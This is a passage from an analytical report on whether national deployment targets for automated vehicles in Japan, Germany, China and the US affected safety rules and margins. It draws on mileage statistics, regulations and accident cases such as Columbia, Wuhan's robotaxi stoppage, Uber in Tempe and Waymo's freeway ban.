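| Strategy: Level 3 cars produced at scale | 2025 | Two models approved in December 2025; large-scale use now due by 2030 | Moved |
| Strategy: Level 4 on the market in specific environments | 2025 | Paid robotaxi services in parts of several cities | Met |
| Engineers: Levels 2 and 3 above half of sales | 2025 | Level 2 alone at 64.9 percent of passenger cars | Met for Level 2, in name for Level 3 |
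| Engineers: Level 4 at 20 percent of sales | 2030 | New edition expects commercial sales in the hundred thousands | Lowered |
| Engineers: commercial Level 4 sales in the millions | 2035 | Pilot fleets in some cities | Not yet due |
| 2026 plan: automated driving in large-scale use | 2030 | Level 3 in pilots | Not yet due |
| 2026 plan: Level 4 on motorways and some urban roads | 2030 | Robotaxis in limited areas | Not yet due |
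| 2026 plan: much safer than human drivers | 2030 | No measure in the target's wording | Not yet due |

The Level 3 row could arguably be labeled "met in name", because Xinhua already describes Level 3 as commercial. But the strategy called for production at scale, and two approved models don't meet even that wording. "Moved" also has a weakness, since the 2026 plan doesn't mention Level 3 by name. If carmakers go straight from Level 2 to Level 4, as some robotaxi operators would prefer, "dropped" will be the better description.

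## Did the dates change the tests that vehicles must pass?

The dates mostly affected when regulators wrote their rules, and there is less evidence that they affected what the rules require. None of the rules in Japan, Germany, China or the United Nations requires the most obvious proof of safety, a driving record long enough to show that a system kills fewer people than human drivers do. States could have met hardly any of their deployment dates under such a requirement.

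### How many miles prove that a car is safe?

A crash-free run of *n* kilometres rules out, at 95 percent confidence, only crash rates above 3/*n*. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the American think tank RAND, applied this reasoning to deaths. Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles in 2013, and 32,719 people died in crashes, which comes to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If *F* is this rate per mile, a tester who wants to claim that a system is no worse than human drivers needs a death-free run of *n* miles:

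*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *F*) ≈ 3 / *F* = 3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover this distance, which is enough only if nobody dies during the test. By the same method, a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. The table gives Kalra and Paddock's results for three claims, with the time the same 100 cars would need.

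| Event counted (95 percent confidence) | No worse than human drivers, if no such event happens during the test | The system's rate, to within 20 percent | 20 percent better than human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 8.8 billion miles (400 years) | 11 billion miles (500 years) |
| Reported injuries | 3.9 million miles (2 months) | 125 million miles (5.7 years) | 161 million miles (7.3 years) |
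| Reported crashes | 1.6 million miles (1 month) | 51 million miles (2.3 years) | 65 million miles (3 years) |

The last column assumes that the system is 20 percent better and that the tester wants an 80 percent chance of detecting that improvement. If it were only 5 percent better on deaths, the test would take 215 billion miles. Safer systems also produce fewer events to count, so their rates are harder to measure.

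The human benchmark has changed too. The American road death rate was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts it at between 1.1 and 1.4 since 2014, with no improvement. A higher human death rate makes the test easier to pass, and at the 2022 figure of 1.34, the minimum falls to about 224 million miles.

### The one fleet that has driven far enough

When Kalra and Paddock wrote their RAND report, Google's 55 test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Waymo grew out of Google's project, and ten years later, by the end of June 2026, it had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. It was driving over 4 million miles a week, almost ten times as many as RAND's hypothetical fleet, so it must have passed 275 million in early July.

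Even so, Waymo can't yet claim that its cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. It says it has too few miles to show a statistically significant difference in fatal crashes, so it counts them together with serious-injury crashes. Its figures imply three crashes in the combined category, where human drivers would have had about 58. At most three of Waymo's recorded crashes were therefore fatal, not counting any for which the police report is still missing.

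If none of the three was fatal, the mileage would imply, with 95 percent confidence, that the true rate is below about 1.1 per 100 million miles, which is almost exactly RAND's benchmark. If all three were fatal, the upper limit would be about 2.9. The comparison is rough, because RAND counted deaths on all American roads and Waymo counts its own vehicles in crashes on city streets, but it shows how much one or two events can change the upper limit.

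Waymo's evidence on injuries is much stronger. The company reports 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had in the same areas, a difference too large to be chance. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an independent American research body, found a similar reduction over about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the Institute's rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

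These results apply only to the places where Waymo drives. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that its cars keep to urban roads the company has mapped in advance. Its cities also get almost no snow. The total combines all the software and hardware versions that Waymo has used without a driver. A strict tester might restart the count after every major update, in which case no version would ever reach 275 million miles.

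Waymo drove these miles after it had begun operating without anyone at the wheel, so they couldn't have informed the decision to release the cars, though they can confirm that it was sound. Regulators overseeing smaller fleets will wait much longer for such confirmation. If Hamburg's twenty test buses each drove 200 km every day, they would need about 300 years to reach 275 million miles.

### What other tests can replace

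Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" and would need other methods, including simulation, scenario tests, pilot studies and closer testing of hardware and software. They also warned that some uncertainty would remain whichever methods developers used.

Simulation is good for testing rare events because engineers can replay a scene, such as a child running out from behind a van, thousands of times at different speeds and in different road conditions. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced the human drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. These results are useful evidence about collisions that people cause, and would have taken decades to collect on the road.

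A simulator can test only what its engineers think to include, though, and its results depend on whether the simulated pedestrians and drivers behave like real ones. The Chandler crashes all involved human drivers, so they could not include failures that only a driverless car can have, such as stopping in the road because it has lost its connection to a control centre. Closed-track tests show how real sensors and brakes behave, but only in a few scenarios with a few repetitions. A pilot tests vehicles in ordinary, unpredictable traffic but collects miles slowly.

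Regulators therefore combine these methods. They also limit where and how fast a vehicle may drive, which reduces the possible surprises. A deployment date could weaken these safeguards, for example by shortening the list of scenarios, letting a pilot end early or opening untested roads.

### Level 3 in Japan and at the United Nations

Japan made Level 3 legal in April 2020 by changing two laws. The Road Transport Vehicle Act now defines an "automated driving device" as sensors, a computer and software that take over all of the driver's perception, prediction, judgement and control. The device must record when it is operating. The transport minister attaches conditions to each device, such as the type of road, the weather and the maximum speed, which puts the operational design domain into law. The Road Traffic Act now sets out the duties of a driver who uses the device.

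Japan aimed to have Level 3 cars on motorways around 2020, and the rules came just in time, as the government had planned. MLIT's account of the reforms begins with the 2018 outline, which called for a review of the rules by 2020. On 31 March 2020, the day before the new law took effect, the ministry issued its procedure for setting the conditions. The timing isn't necessarily a sign of haste, because Japanese ministries often finish such documents on the last day of the fiscal year.

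The UN rule followed within three months. Most UN vehicle rules come from a forum called WP.29, and countries that adopt one of its regulations recognise each other's approvals under it. In June 2020 the forum adopted Regulation 157, which covered Level 3 automated lane keeping on motorways at up to 60 km/h. The car must detect whether the driver is available, ask the driver to take over in good time, and stop if nobody responds. It must not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". The standard for this is a competent and careful human driver, whose reactions the regulation models for situations such as another car cutting in. A carmaker can pass this scenario test without driving millions of miles.

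At the same session, the forum adopted rules on cybersecurity and software updates, which MLIT then brought into Japanese law along with Regulation 157. Slides by an MLIT official list Japan as vice-chair or co-chair of many of the groups that wrote the UN rules on automated driving. Japan's 2020 date may have encouraged it to take these posts, though carmakers that export to Europe would have wanted common rules anyway.

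In June 2022 the forum raised the speed limit to 130 km/h and allowed automatic lane changes. The fastest Level 3 car in Germany still drives itself only up to 95 km/h, so the rule has not held carmakers back.

### Japan's permit for driverless services

Japan had promised driverless services in limited areas by 2020, but companies could not apply for a Level 4 permit that year because none existed. Parliament passed the necessary law only in April 2022, and according to MLIT, driving without a driver became possible in April 2023.

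According to JSAE, an operator must now submit a plan to the prefecture's public safety commission, which oversees the local police. The plan gives the route and the procedure to follow after an accident. The system must stop the vehicle immediately and safely when the conditions for its use no longer apply. The operator's appointed supervisor must take the necessary measures after a crash.

The transport ministry added rules for bus, taxi and haulage companies, which must keep their services as safe as they were with drivers. An expert group worked on the rules from June 2022 to January 2023, and the ministry prepared the changes in March, a month before the first permits became possible.

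The targets did influence work on the next rules. In 2022 a National Police Agency study committee used the roadmap's dates for Level 4 cars and trucks on motorways, around 2025 and later, to decide which parts of the traffic law to examine next. This is the best evidence that a date can lead regulators to start early, because the committee explicitly worked from the dates. The cars and trucks are late, but the dates gave officials a reason to examine the law before a manufacturer applied.

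### Germany's three safeguards

Germany's 2017 law allowed drivers to turn their attention away from traffic while the system was driving, provided they stayed alert enough to take over. It also required a device that records whether the person or the system was driving.

The 2021 law for Level 4 has three safeguards. The KBA approves the vehicle, which must be able to reach a safe stop on its own and must prioritise protecting human life if it can't avoid causing harm. The responsible state authority approves the operating area. The vehicle's owner provides a technical supervisor, who can switch off the vehicle remotely or approve a manoeuvre it proposes when it gets stuck. The supervisor doesn't have to watch the vehicle constantly, so one person could look after several.

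These safeguards check the vehicle and its route separately. A shuttle might be sound but unsuited to a steep street with trams, and the state authority can refuse that street without questioning the shuttle's soundness. A mileage test could not easily make this distinction because it gives a single figure for all the roads a vehicle has used.

Parliament quickly passed the bill that the cabinet had approved in February 2021, and the law took effect in July, before the coalition's own deadline, the end of the term. The government met that deadline partly by leaving the difficult details for later. The cabinet adopted the detailed procedures about seven months after the law took effect. The first dated timetable for services came almost three years after those procedures, so it can't have hurried the rules.

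### China's pilots and its late standard

China began with experiments and wrote its binding standard last. Under the pilot programme of November 2023, the ministries examine individual models and allow them on the road only in designated areas. CCID calls this the first national admission scheme for Level 3 and 4 vehicles. In August 2024 the government issued its first mandatory standards for connected cars, covering cybersecurity, software updates and the recorder for automated driving. Some cities had acted earlier, including Shenzhen, which issued China's first local regulation for such vehicles in June 2022 and made wider testing and demonstration possible there.

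The standard for the driving itself, GB 44721-2026, takes effect on 1 July 2027. TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026) reports that it replaces a recommended standard from 2024 and also covers remote assistance. According to China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026), manufacturers must use simulation, track tests and road tests, and must manage safety throughout the vehicle's life. Level 3 cars must monitor whether the driver is ready to take over. The standard does not cover automated parking.

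According to 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉"趴窝"百日* (2026), the version that drafters completed in June 2026 includes a clause requiring a vehicle to choose a reasonable course of action by itself when its connection is unstable or remote help fails. The clause responds to a weakness of driverless fleets seen that March, when robotaxis in Wuhan lost their connections and stopped in the road.

The government wanted Level 3 cars in production at scale by the end of 2025, but the standard will not bind carmakers until 18 months later. Officials did not rush the standard to meet the target. They may have rushed the first approvals, which came 16 days before the deadline, but they also restricted the cars to named roads and low speeds.

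### Rules set against targets

| Rule | In force | Target | Due | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan: Level 3 vehicles and drivers | April 2020 | Level 3 cars on motorways | Around 2020 | In step |
| Japan: Level 4 operating permit | April 2023 | Driverless services in limited areas | 2020 | Rule over two years late |
| Japan: Level 4 operating permit | April 2023 | Services in about 50 places | Around fiscal 2025 | Rule about three years early |
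| Germany: Level 4 law | July 2021 | Move to regular operation | 2026 | Rule about five years early |
| China: pilot admission | November 2023 | Level 3 production at scale | 2025 | Rule two years early |
| China: GB 44721-2026 | July 2027 | Level 3 production at scale | 2025 | Rule 18 months late |
| Japan: vehicles without a driver's seat | December 2026, planned | 10,000 automated service vehicles | Fiscal 2030 | Rule about four years early |

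There is no consistent pattern. Germany had rules ready years before its target but no services to use them. Japan's government set 2020 as the target for both Level 3 and Level 4. The Level 3 rules were ready on time, but the first Level 4 permits came after the target. Level 3 was easier because a driver remained responsible for taking over and existing traffic law needed fewer changes.

### Two-month screening

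In 2024 Fumio Kishida, then Japan's prime minister, promised that the authorities would screen applications for Level 4 services within two months. He set this deadline while the government was trying to have such services in about 50 places by around fiscal 2025.

Two months is too short to learn much from driving. A bus that covers 100 km a day would drive about 6,000 km, and a crash-free run of that length rules out only crash rates worse than one in 2,000 km. Six crash-free months would rule out rates worse than one in 6,000 km, but even one crash in 6,000 km is far more than any bus company would accept. Inspectors have to rely on the design, the documents and the route either way, so a shorter screening loses little statistical evidence.

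A two-month limit can still make inspections less thorough. Inspectors have less time to question the maker or repeat a failed test, and if they examine a vehicle in May and June, they will not see how it handles snow. Much depends on when the two months begin. If they begin only when the application is complete, the applicant does most of the work beforehand and the limit mainly reduces administrative delay. If they begin when the application is first submitted, inspectors may have to choose between refusing an unfinished application and passing it.

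The promise did not bring a rush of permits. Slow screening was probably not the main obstacle, since most complaints from government-supported areas were about difficult traffic situations, poor mobile reception and money.

### Certifying cars without a steering wheel

Japan's current reform changes the tests more than the two-month promise did. Until now the transport ministry has examined vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals case by case. The government wants to certify them under a uniform standard so that companies can mass-produce robotaxis, according to IT之家's *日本拟修订汽车安全认证标准，为L4、L5级自动驾驶车辆量产铺路* (2026), which relays a Nikkei Asia report. 东方财富网's *日本计划认证无方向盘的L4级自动驾驶汽车* (2026) describes this as bulk certification from December 2026.

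"Bulk" approval mostly means that the ministry would treat these vehicles like ordinary cars. Regulators approve an ordinary model once, and the maker then builds thousands of copies. Inspectors may examine the design at least as thoroughly as before. The risk is that a fault they miss goes into every copy, whereas under individual approval it might have affected three shuttles in one town.

The ministry published its draft on 19 November 2026. 日本時事新聞's *運転席の無い自動運転車を想定、保安基準に新区分* (2026) explains the new category, which covers vehicles that can't exceed 6 km/h unless the automated system is driving. That is roughly walking pace, enough to move a vehicle around a depot. Existing rules require, for example, a steering gear that is unlikely to injure the driver in a crash and a view behind from the driver's seat. The ministry wants to change them because some of these vehicles will have no driver's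 seat.

It would also drop the rules on occupant protection, including those for seats and seat belts, for vehicles that carry only goods and so have no occupants to protect. According to IT之家, makers of goods vehicles would not have to do the crash test with dummies but would have to make sure that a system failure doesn't cause an accident. Taxis and buses would still need the crash test.

Other parts of the draft are stricter than the current rules. They bring in UN Regulation 185, a general regulation for automated driving systems that WP.29 adopted in June 2026. Applicants would have to document a safety management system and show how they will manage safety once the vehicles are on the road. Companies that fit an automated system to an existing vehicle would have to show similar competence. Japan would also accept Regulation 185 approvals from other countries that apply it. The United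 States has not joined the agreement on mutual recognition, so American makers can't rely on self-certification in Japan.

The public has until the morning of 19 December to comment, and the ministry plans to publish the final rules on 25 December, which leaves six days to consider the comments. Most of the rules take effect on 27 December, and those on the automated system on 30 January 2027. By comparison, China's manufacturers have almost 11 months between the release of their standard and the day they must comply with it.

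The goal of 10,000 vehicles by fiscal 2030 helps to explain why the government wants a uniform standard, since nobody could examine that many vehicles one at a time. It doesn't explain the rush before New Year. Japan is matching the date when other UN changes from the June session take effect, 27 December. An expert group had also been discussing how to adapt the standards to driverless vehicles well before the cabinet set the goal, and its report, which MLIT published in March 2025, has a section on the question.

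### Did the dates produce better rules?

When a government sets a deployment year, its officials have a reason to find out which laws would prevent deployment. Japan is the best example, since the 2018 outline and the police committee both based their schedules on the target dates. Without these dates, the ministries might have waited for a carmaker to apply, and the first applicant would have faced years of legal work.

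A deployment date for vehicles is neither necessary nor sufficient for early rules. Germany's parliament passed a full Level 4 law without a dated plan for services, while China's 2025 target didn't produce a binding standard by 2025. The German case suggests that a date for the law itself may work better, because parliament can meet it without help from engineers.

Early rules also have a drawback, because officials who write them before the vehicles exist have to guess what the vehicles will look like. Germany's authorities couldn't fully practise their approval procedure because they lacked a vehicle, and Japan is now rewriting standards that assume a driver's seat. UN officials had to widen Regulation 157 after two years. Such revisions are acceptable if everyone expects them.

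Kalra and Paddock recommended planned adaptive regulation, in which pilots produce knowledge, and officials review it on a schedule and change the requirements accordingly. China's sequence comes closest to this, with pilots from 2023, a recommended standard in 2024 and a binding one in 2027. It is also the one that missed its date, which the ministries could probably have met only by skipping a step.

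## Did the dates reduce safety margins?

A safety margin is how far a system's demonstrated safety, and the evidence for it, exceed the minimum that regulators require for release. Dates had little visible effect on the rules for automated vehicles, but operators and officials can follow every rule and still reduce the margin, for example by approving a system after the shortest permitted test or omitting an optional safeguard. The question is whether a public date makes them do this.

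The best evidence would come from an inquiry that had access to internal documents and found that schedule pressure led to a release. The next best would be a test cut short or a safeguard removed as the date approached. A higher rate of harm in places with a date than in places without one would be only weak evidence, because the places also differ in speed, traffic and distance driven.

### The date behind the Columbia accident

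The clearest case is the space shuttle Columbia, which broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank 81.9 seconds after lift-off and hit the left wing. The official inquiry, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003), also examined schedule pressure, because NASA employees had volunteered comments about the date 19 February 2004, more than a year after the launch.

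On that day a shuttle was due to take a module called Node 2 to the International Space Station, completing its American core. In 2001 the station was over budget and behind schedule, and NASA hoped to regain the trust of the White House and Congress by keeping to the plan. The date was realistic at the time. Managers had derived it from a limit of four shuttle flights to the station a year, and they assumed they could move it if they had a good reason. By late summer 2002 delays had used up most of the spare time in the schedule, but the date stayed, and NASA would have had to launch ten flights in under 16 months to meet it.

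The Board showed how this changed the work. In monthly briefings to NASA's head, managers typically used more than half their slides to cover Node 2 and the days of slack left before its launch. Headquarters sent them a screen saver that counted down to the date. To win back time, they cut the scope of some tests, planned to work through holidays, and skipped or deferred tests they had earlier called requirements. Seven flight controllers on Columbia's mission lacked current certification. In December 2002 the managers still expected to miss the date by one to two months, despite the extra risk they were taking to meet it.

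The most important link is how managers handled the loss of foam. In October 2002, foam from the same part of the tank hit a booster on another flight. Managers had classified each earlier known loss of this kind as an "in-flight anomaly", a serious category. This time they recorded an ordinary task, due after the next launch, and later postponed it until after Columbia's launch. While Columbia was in orbit, Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, asked about the foam mostly because of what it meant for the following flight. She wrote that the rationale for flying on after October "was lousy then and still is".

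Even with this evidence, the Board was cautious, concluding that the date had influenced many decisions before the launch and "may well have subtly influenced" how managers handled the foam. Senior managers denied undue pressure, but employees described it, and the Board thought the evidence favoured the employees. The foam problem was also much older than the date. NASA had known since 1983 that foam could come off that part of the tank, and its managers had gradually come to treat foam losses as a maintenance matter. At most, the date explains why they did not take their last chances to stop flying.

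Deadlines can reduce safety margins without anyone deciding to be reckless. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board quoted the physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the 1986 loss of the shuttle Challenger. He wrote that when engineers cannot keep up with a launch schedule, "the criteria are altered so that flights may still be certified in time". The Board called the Node 2 date an "artificial requirement", but it did not recommend giving up deadlines. It wanted NASA to reassess them regularly, so that managers would recognise any added risk and decide whether to accept it.

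### The shuttle in the athletes' village

The Tokyo Games also had a fixed date. On 26 August 2021, one of Toyota's e-Palette shuttles hit Aramitsu Kitazono, a visually impaired judo athlete, on a pedestrian crossing in the Paralympic village. BBC's *Tokyo 2020* reports that he suffered cuts and bruises and had to withdraw from his event.

Japan's committee for automated-vehicle accidents reconstructed the collision in *自動運転車事故調査報告書* (自動運転車事故調査委員会, 2023). The shuttle was a Level 2 vehicle, so its operator was responsible for watching the road. It was turning right at a junction without traffic lights and slowed for the crossing. Just before it stopped, the operator pressed "GO". This command was designed to make the system ignore obstacles on the pavement beside the crossing, though not on the crossing itself. The shuttle was speeding up again when Kitazono turned towards the road, and the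 operator pressed "SLOW DOWN" too late. A few days after the accident, Toyota (2021) gave a slightly different account, in which the shuttle had stopped completely and the operator had checked that it was safe to go on.

The guides around the shuttle were also badly prepared. Their security firm had taught them to hold back pedestrians instead of the shuttle, although pedestrians had priority. Toyota had asked for traffic lights at the junction, but after talks with the organising committee, guides were used instead, without a proper agreement on how many there should be.

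The missing lights come closest in this case to a safeguard that somebody gave up. The committee does not attribute their absence to lack of time in its findings on the causes. Time does not seem to have been especially short, since the postponement of the Games had given everyone another year. Toyota had obtained the shuttle's exemption from normal vehicle rules in July 2020, and the operators had about 33 hours of driving lessons and 98 hours of theory before they trained in the village.

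The inquiry was not designed to find schedule pressure, though, and none of its chapters deals with the timetable. The committee works to prevent similar accidents and does not assign blame. Its chairman, Suda (2024), explains in *原因究明と再発防止のための事故調査及び情報共有について* that the police agency and the transport ministry commission its work, and both also help approve automated vehicles. The inquiry also lacked the shuttle's detailed sensor records of the collision, which were lost when the operator pressed the emergency stop and cut all power.

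The shuttles were running again after five days, while the Paralympics were still on. Toyota and the organisers added safeguards first, though the timing suggests pressure from the event. They raised the number of guides at junctions from six to more than 20 and made the service less automated by having operators control speed and stopping by hand. Toyota's chief executive, Akio Toyoda, said the accident showed that autonomous vehicles were "not yet realistic for normal roads", according to Electrek's *Toyota suspends all self-driving vehicles at Paralympic Games after collision with athlete* (2021).

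### Eiheiji and the local trials

A more specific target date applied to the cart that hit a parked bicycle in Eiheiji on 29 October 2023. The industry ministry, 経済産業省, had set up a project to achieve a Level 4 service in a limited area in fiscal 2022. Its plan for Eiheiji called for the partners to obtain Level 4 approval within that year and turn the service into a business from fiscal 2023. The transport ministry approved the cart on 30 March 2023, one day before the fiscal year ended.

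If the approval had been equally likely on any day of the year, the chance of its falling on one of the last two days would have been about 1 in 180, so the project's deadline very probably affected when officials signed. They had another reason to finish by then, because the traffic law that allowed driverless services took effect on 1 April, as MLIT noted in its announcement. The service opened on 21 May, seven weeks after the deadline.

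The case that anyone rushed the preparation is much weaker. According to 永平寺町's *自動運転「ZEN drive」の取組について* (2023), the government chose the town for trials in fiscal 2016, from 33 applicants. The carts then ran in several trials, one lasting seven months, before the Level 3 service began. Few automated vehicles are likely to have had more testing on their own route. More testing might still have revealed that the camera could miss a bicycle, but the service stopped within a day, as The Malaysian Insight's *Japan’s first fully autonomous vehicle suspended* (2023) reported, and officials did not rush to restart it.

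A bus trial in Hachioji, in western Tokyo, gives more cause for concern. On 29 August 2025 the bus was running at Level 2 with a driver when it swerved left and hit a tree at about 10 km/h, slightly injuring three people. According to the Tokyo Metropolitan Government's *八王子市（高尾地区）における自動運転バスの衝突事故*, the software had read an out-of-date target position and steered back towards it, and the collision-avoidance function did not act. Investigators found that the fault dated from the development stage. The same bus model had already received Level 4 approval elsewhere. If those buses ran the same software, the inspectors had also missed the fault.

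The transport ministry (MLIT)'s guide for local committees, *地域コミッティ向け事故事例紹介*, lists the accidents and incidents involving automated functions in trials the ministry supports: one in 2022, two in 2023 and five in 2024. The ministry attributes the rise to the growing scale of the programme. The guide gives no distances, so nobody can tell from these figures whether driving became more dangerous per kilometre.

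The ministry's list of contributing factors includes too little checking beforehand, obstacle avoidance that was missing or partly switched off, and settings that kept a bus from making its automatic safe stop. In one case, a team entered a route and began preparatory runs without checking the route on site, and the bus scraped a kerb.

This is what a reduced safety margin would look like, but the ministry does not say why the teams skipped these steps. Inexperience could explain it, and so could the one-year subsidies, because a team that takes too long over its checks may have no money left to run the bus. If a deadline contributed, it was more likely the end of the fiscal year than the national target of 50 places.

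### Driver assistance and the Xiaomi crash

On 29 March 2025 a Xiaomi SU7 with its driver assistance switched on crashed at motorway roadworks in eastern China, killing three students. By Xiaomi's account, the car was travelling at 116 km/h when the system warned of an obstacle. The driver took over, but too late to keep it from hitting a concrete barrier a few seconds after the warning.

The car was at Level 2, so the crash was outside the state's Level 3 target for 2025, and officials were not waiting for Xiaomi to meet a date. Carmakers had a commercial reason to sell driver assistance, and the state's enthusiasm for smart cars may have helped them overstate what it could do. That would be an effect of industrial policy in general, and it is hard to see what the 2025 date added. Public accounts of the crash cover the car, the driver and the warning, but not whether the target affected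 Xiaomi's development schedule.

### A stopped fleet in Wuhan

On the night of 31 March 2026, people in Wuhan began calling the traffic police about robotaxis stopped in the road. The cars belonged to Apollo Go (萝卜快跑), Baidu's robotaxi service. 凤凰网 puts the number at 80 to 100, on the second and third ring roads and other main routes. ETNews' *우한 로보택시 집단 정지 사태* (2026) gives "dozens", and San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents* (2026) gives about a hundred.

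When the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, their software followed what engineers call a minimal-risk strategy, which in this case meant stopping where they were. That may be a good choice for one car on a quiet street, but on a ring road the stopped robotaxis were obstacles, and several drivers ran into the back of them.

The shared connection made this much worse. Suppose a city has 100 robotaxis, and each loses its connection once in 1,000 hours of driving. If the failures are independent, one car stops every ten hours or so, and a recovery team can fetch it. If all the connections depend on one platform that fails once in 1,000 hours, each car stops as often as before, but all 100 stop at the same moment. A test of individual cars would give the same result in both cases.

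The emergency calls failed as well. One passenger was stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours until the traffic police arrived, because neither the SOS button nor the phone on the rear screen brought help. A passenger told reporters that the system cut off each call from the emergency button and that the customer line answered only after more than 20 attempts, according to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). Baidu had designed the help line as the safeguard for stranded passengers, but it was unavailable on the night when passengers across the whole fleet needed it.

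The Wuhan police reached a preliminary finding of a system fault, but this does not show why Baidu had accepted a design in which every car could stop at once. A state deployment date is an unlikely reason, because China had already met its 2025 target for Level 4 and the 2030 targets came out only in September. Baidu had also been carrying passengers in Wuhan without a driver since 2022.

Company targets are a more plausible source of pressure. 凤凰网 reports that the managers of Baidu's driving business first pursued test mileage and numbers of licences, then profit per ride. Managers can count kilometres and licences every week, but they can't see the risk of a shared failure until one happens. This explanation is an inference from what the company measured, and nobody has published evidence that Baidu dropped a test to meet a target.

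Baidu suspended its service throughout Wuhan on 1 April. The authorities also froze new robotaxi permits for several months, which held up other companies too. *Robotaxis en Chine : Momenta relance les tests à Shenzhen* (Tessier, 2026) links the freeze to the stoppage. On 21 July Momenta announced that it had permission for road tests in Shenzhen, which had just revised its rules and sorted its roads into tiers, according to Gasgoo's *Momenta Robotaxi Obtains Shenzhen Road Testing License* (2026). Two days later San Vicente reported that robotaxi authorisations were back in force across the country. By 3 August passengers could call Baidu's cars again in three Wuhan districts.

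The authorities lifted the freeze almost a year before July 2027, when the national standard will require cars to handle a lost connection on their own. They may have checked privately that Baidu had solved the problem. If they didn't, the early return is more likely to have reduced safety margins than anything that happened before the stoppage.

### Places without a state date

Some of the worst accidents involving self-driving cars happened in the United States, which set no date for deploying them on ordinary roads. On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's operator had been looking at her phone. It also blamed Uber's weak safety culture and poor supervision of operators, and criticised Arizona's oversight. The car's sensors had detected Herzberg more than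 five seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and was not designed to expect pedestrians outside a crossing.

Uber had removed two safeguards. It had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one a few months earlier, and its engineers had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever Uber's own system was driving. The New York Times reported that the team was under pressure to offer a driverless service by the end of 2018, a date Uber had set itself. The investigators did not name the date as a cause, so even in this case the link between the date and the removed safeguards rests on press reports.

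On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco threw a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the robotaxi pulled over, dragging her about six metres. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, partly because it believed the company had withheld information. General Motors had been aiming for $1 billion in revenue from Cruise in 2025.

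Waymo has a far better record, but it too has expanded faster than its cars could handle. It opened motorway rides to the public in November 2025 and stopped them in May 2026 after its cars drove into construction zones. It recalled the software of 3,871 vehicles and resumed the rides in late July. According to Popa's *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (2026), three of its cars entered a closed construction area on Highway 101 near Burlingame on 5 November, and the next day another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic.

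California's DMV banned Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). Waymo must show that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and similar conditions before they can return. The company says the incidents on Highway 101 caused no collisions or injuries. It has also paused freeway rides in its other markets, its second halt of the year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). CNA's *Waymo pauses robotaxi rides on US freeways after California ban* (2026) described the ban as a setback to a push for rapid expansion.

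It would be a mistake to conclude from this that state dates make vehicles safer, because American fleets drive much farther and much faster. Uber's car hit Herzberg at about 63 km/h, when it had about 27 times the kinetic energy it would have had at the 12 km/h of an Eiheiji cart. Japan's towns achieved much of their safety by running vehicles slowly on short routes, and a town with no national target to help meet could do the same.

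The American cases show that company deadlines and competition can produce the effects critics attribute to state dates. The removal of a second operator is better evidence of a lost safeguard than anything in the Japanese or Chinese cases. A state can also encourage these effects without setting a date, as Arizona's governor did when he invited Uber in with a promise of light regulation.

### Regulators who let a date pass

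If officials commonly gave up safety to meet their deployment dates, they would probably meet more of them. China's ministries let their 2025 date for Level 3 production pass with only two models approved, both with restrictions. According to press reports collected in the OECD's *China Delays Mass Production of Self-Driving Cars After Fatal AI Crash*, the government had slowed its plans because of the Xiaomi crash.

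The crash and the delay are probably connected, although the crash involved Level 2. A driver who was supposed to be watching the road had too little time to take over, and at Level 3 the driver is allowed to look away. This gave regulators a strong reason to doubt the handover. The crash was probably not the only cause of the delay, though. Nine months after choosing the companies for their pilot, the ministries had still approved no car, and the binding standard was years away. The machine-written summaries that accompany the reports collected by the OECD give the crash more weight than this timetable supports.

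Japan's officials also accepted a public failure to meet their target of 50 places, though they could have come much closer by approving vehicles that still needed a driver at every difficult right turn. Hamburg's operators kept their safety drivers although the German government wanted regular operation in 2026. The American aviation regulator missed its statutory deadline for civil drones.

The people in charge faced few consequences for missing these dates. No Japanese or German official faced a fine, and a ministry could put a later year in its next plan. NASA's managers, by contrast, believed that missing a date would lose them the support of the White House and Congress, and they also decided whether a shuttle was safe to launch. A date is most dangerous when the people who would suffer for missing it can also relax the safety test.

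Abe's loose wording may have protected safety in a similar way, because the organisers of the Games could keep a person aboard every shuttle and still present automated driving to the world. If Abe had promised shuttles without operators, the organisers would have had to break the promise or remove the operators.

### How strong is the causal case?

The table lists the state date that could have mattered in each case and whether investigators connected the schedule with the accident.

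| Case | State date | Harm | Schedule pressure in the official findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Columbia, 2003 | Node 2 launch on 19 February 2004 | Seven deaths | Found, with a cautious link to the foam decisions |
| Uber, Tempe, 2018 | None | One death | Not among the stated causes; press reported a company target |
| Toyota shuttle, 2021 | Tokyo Games | One slight injury | Not among the stated causes |
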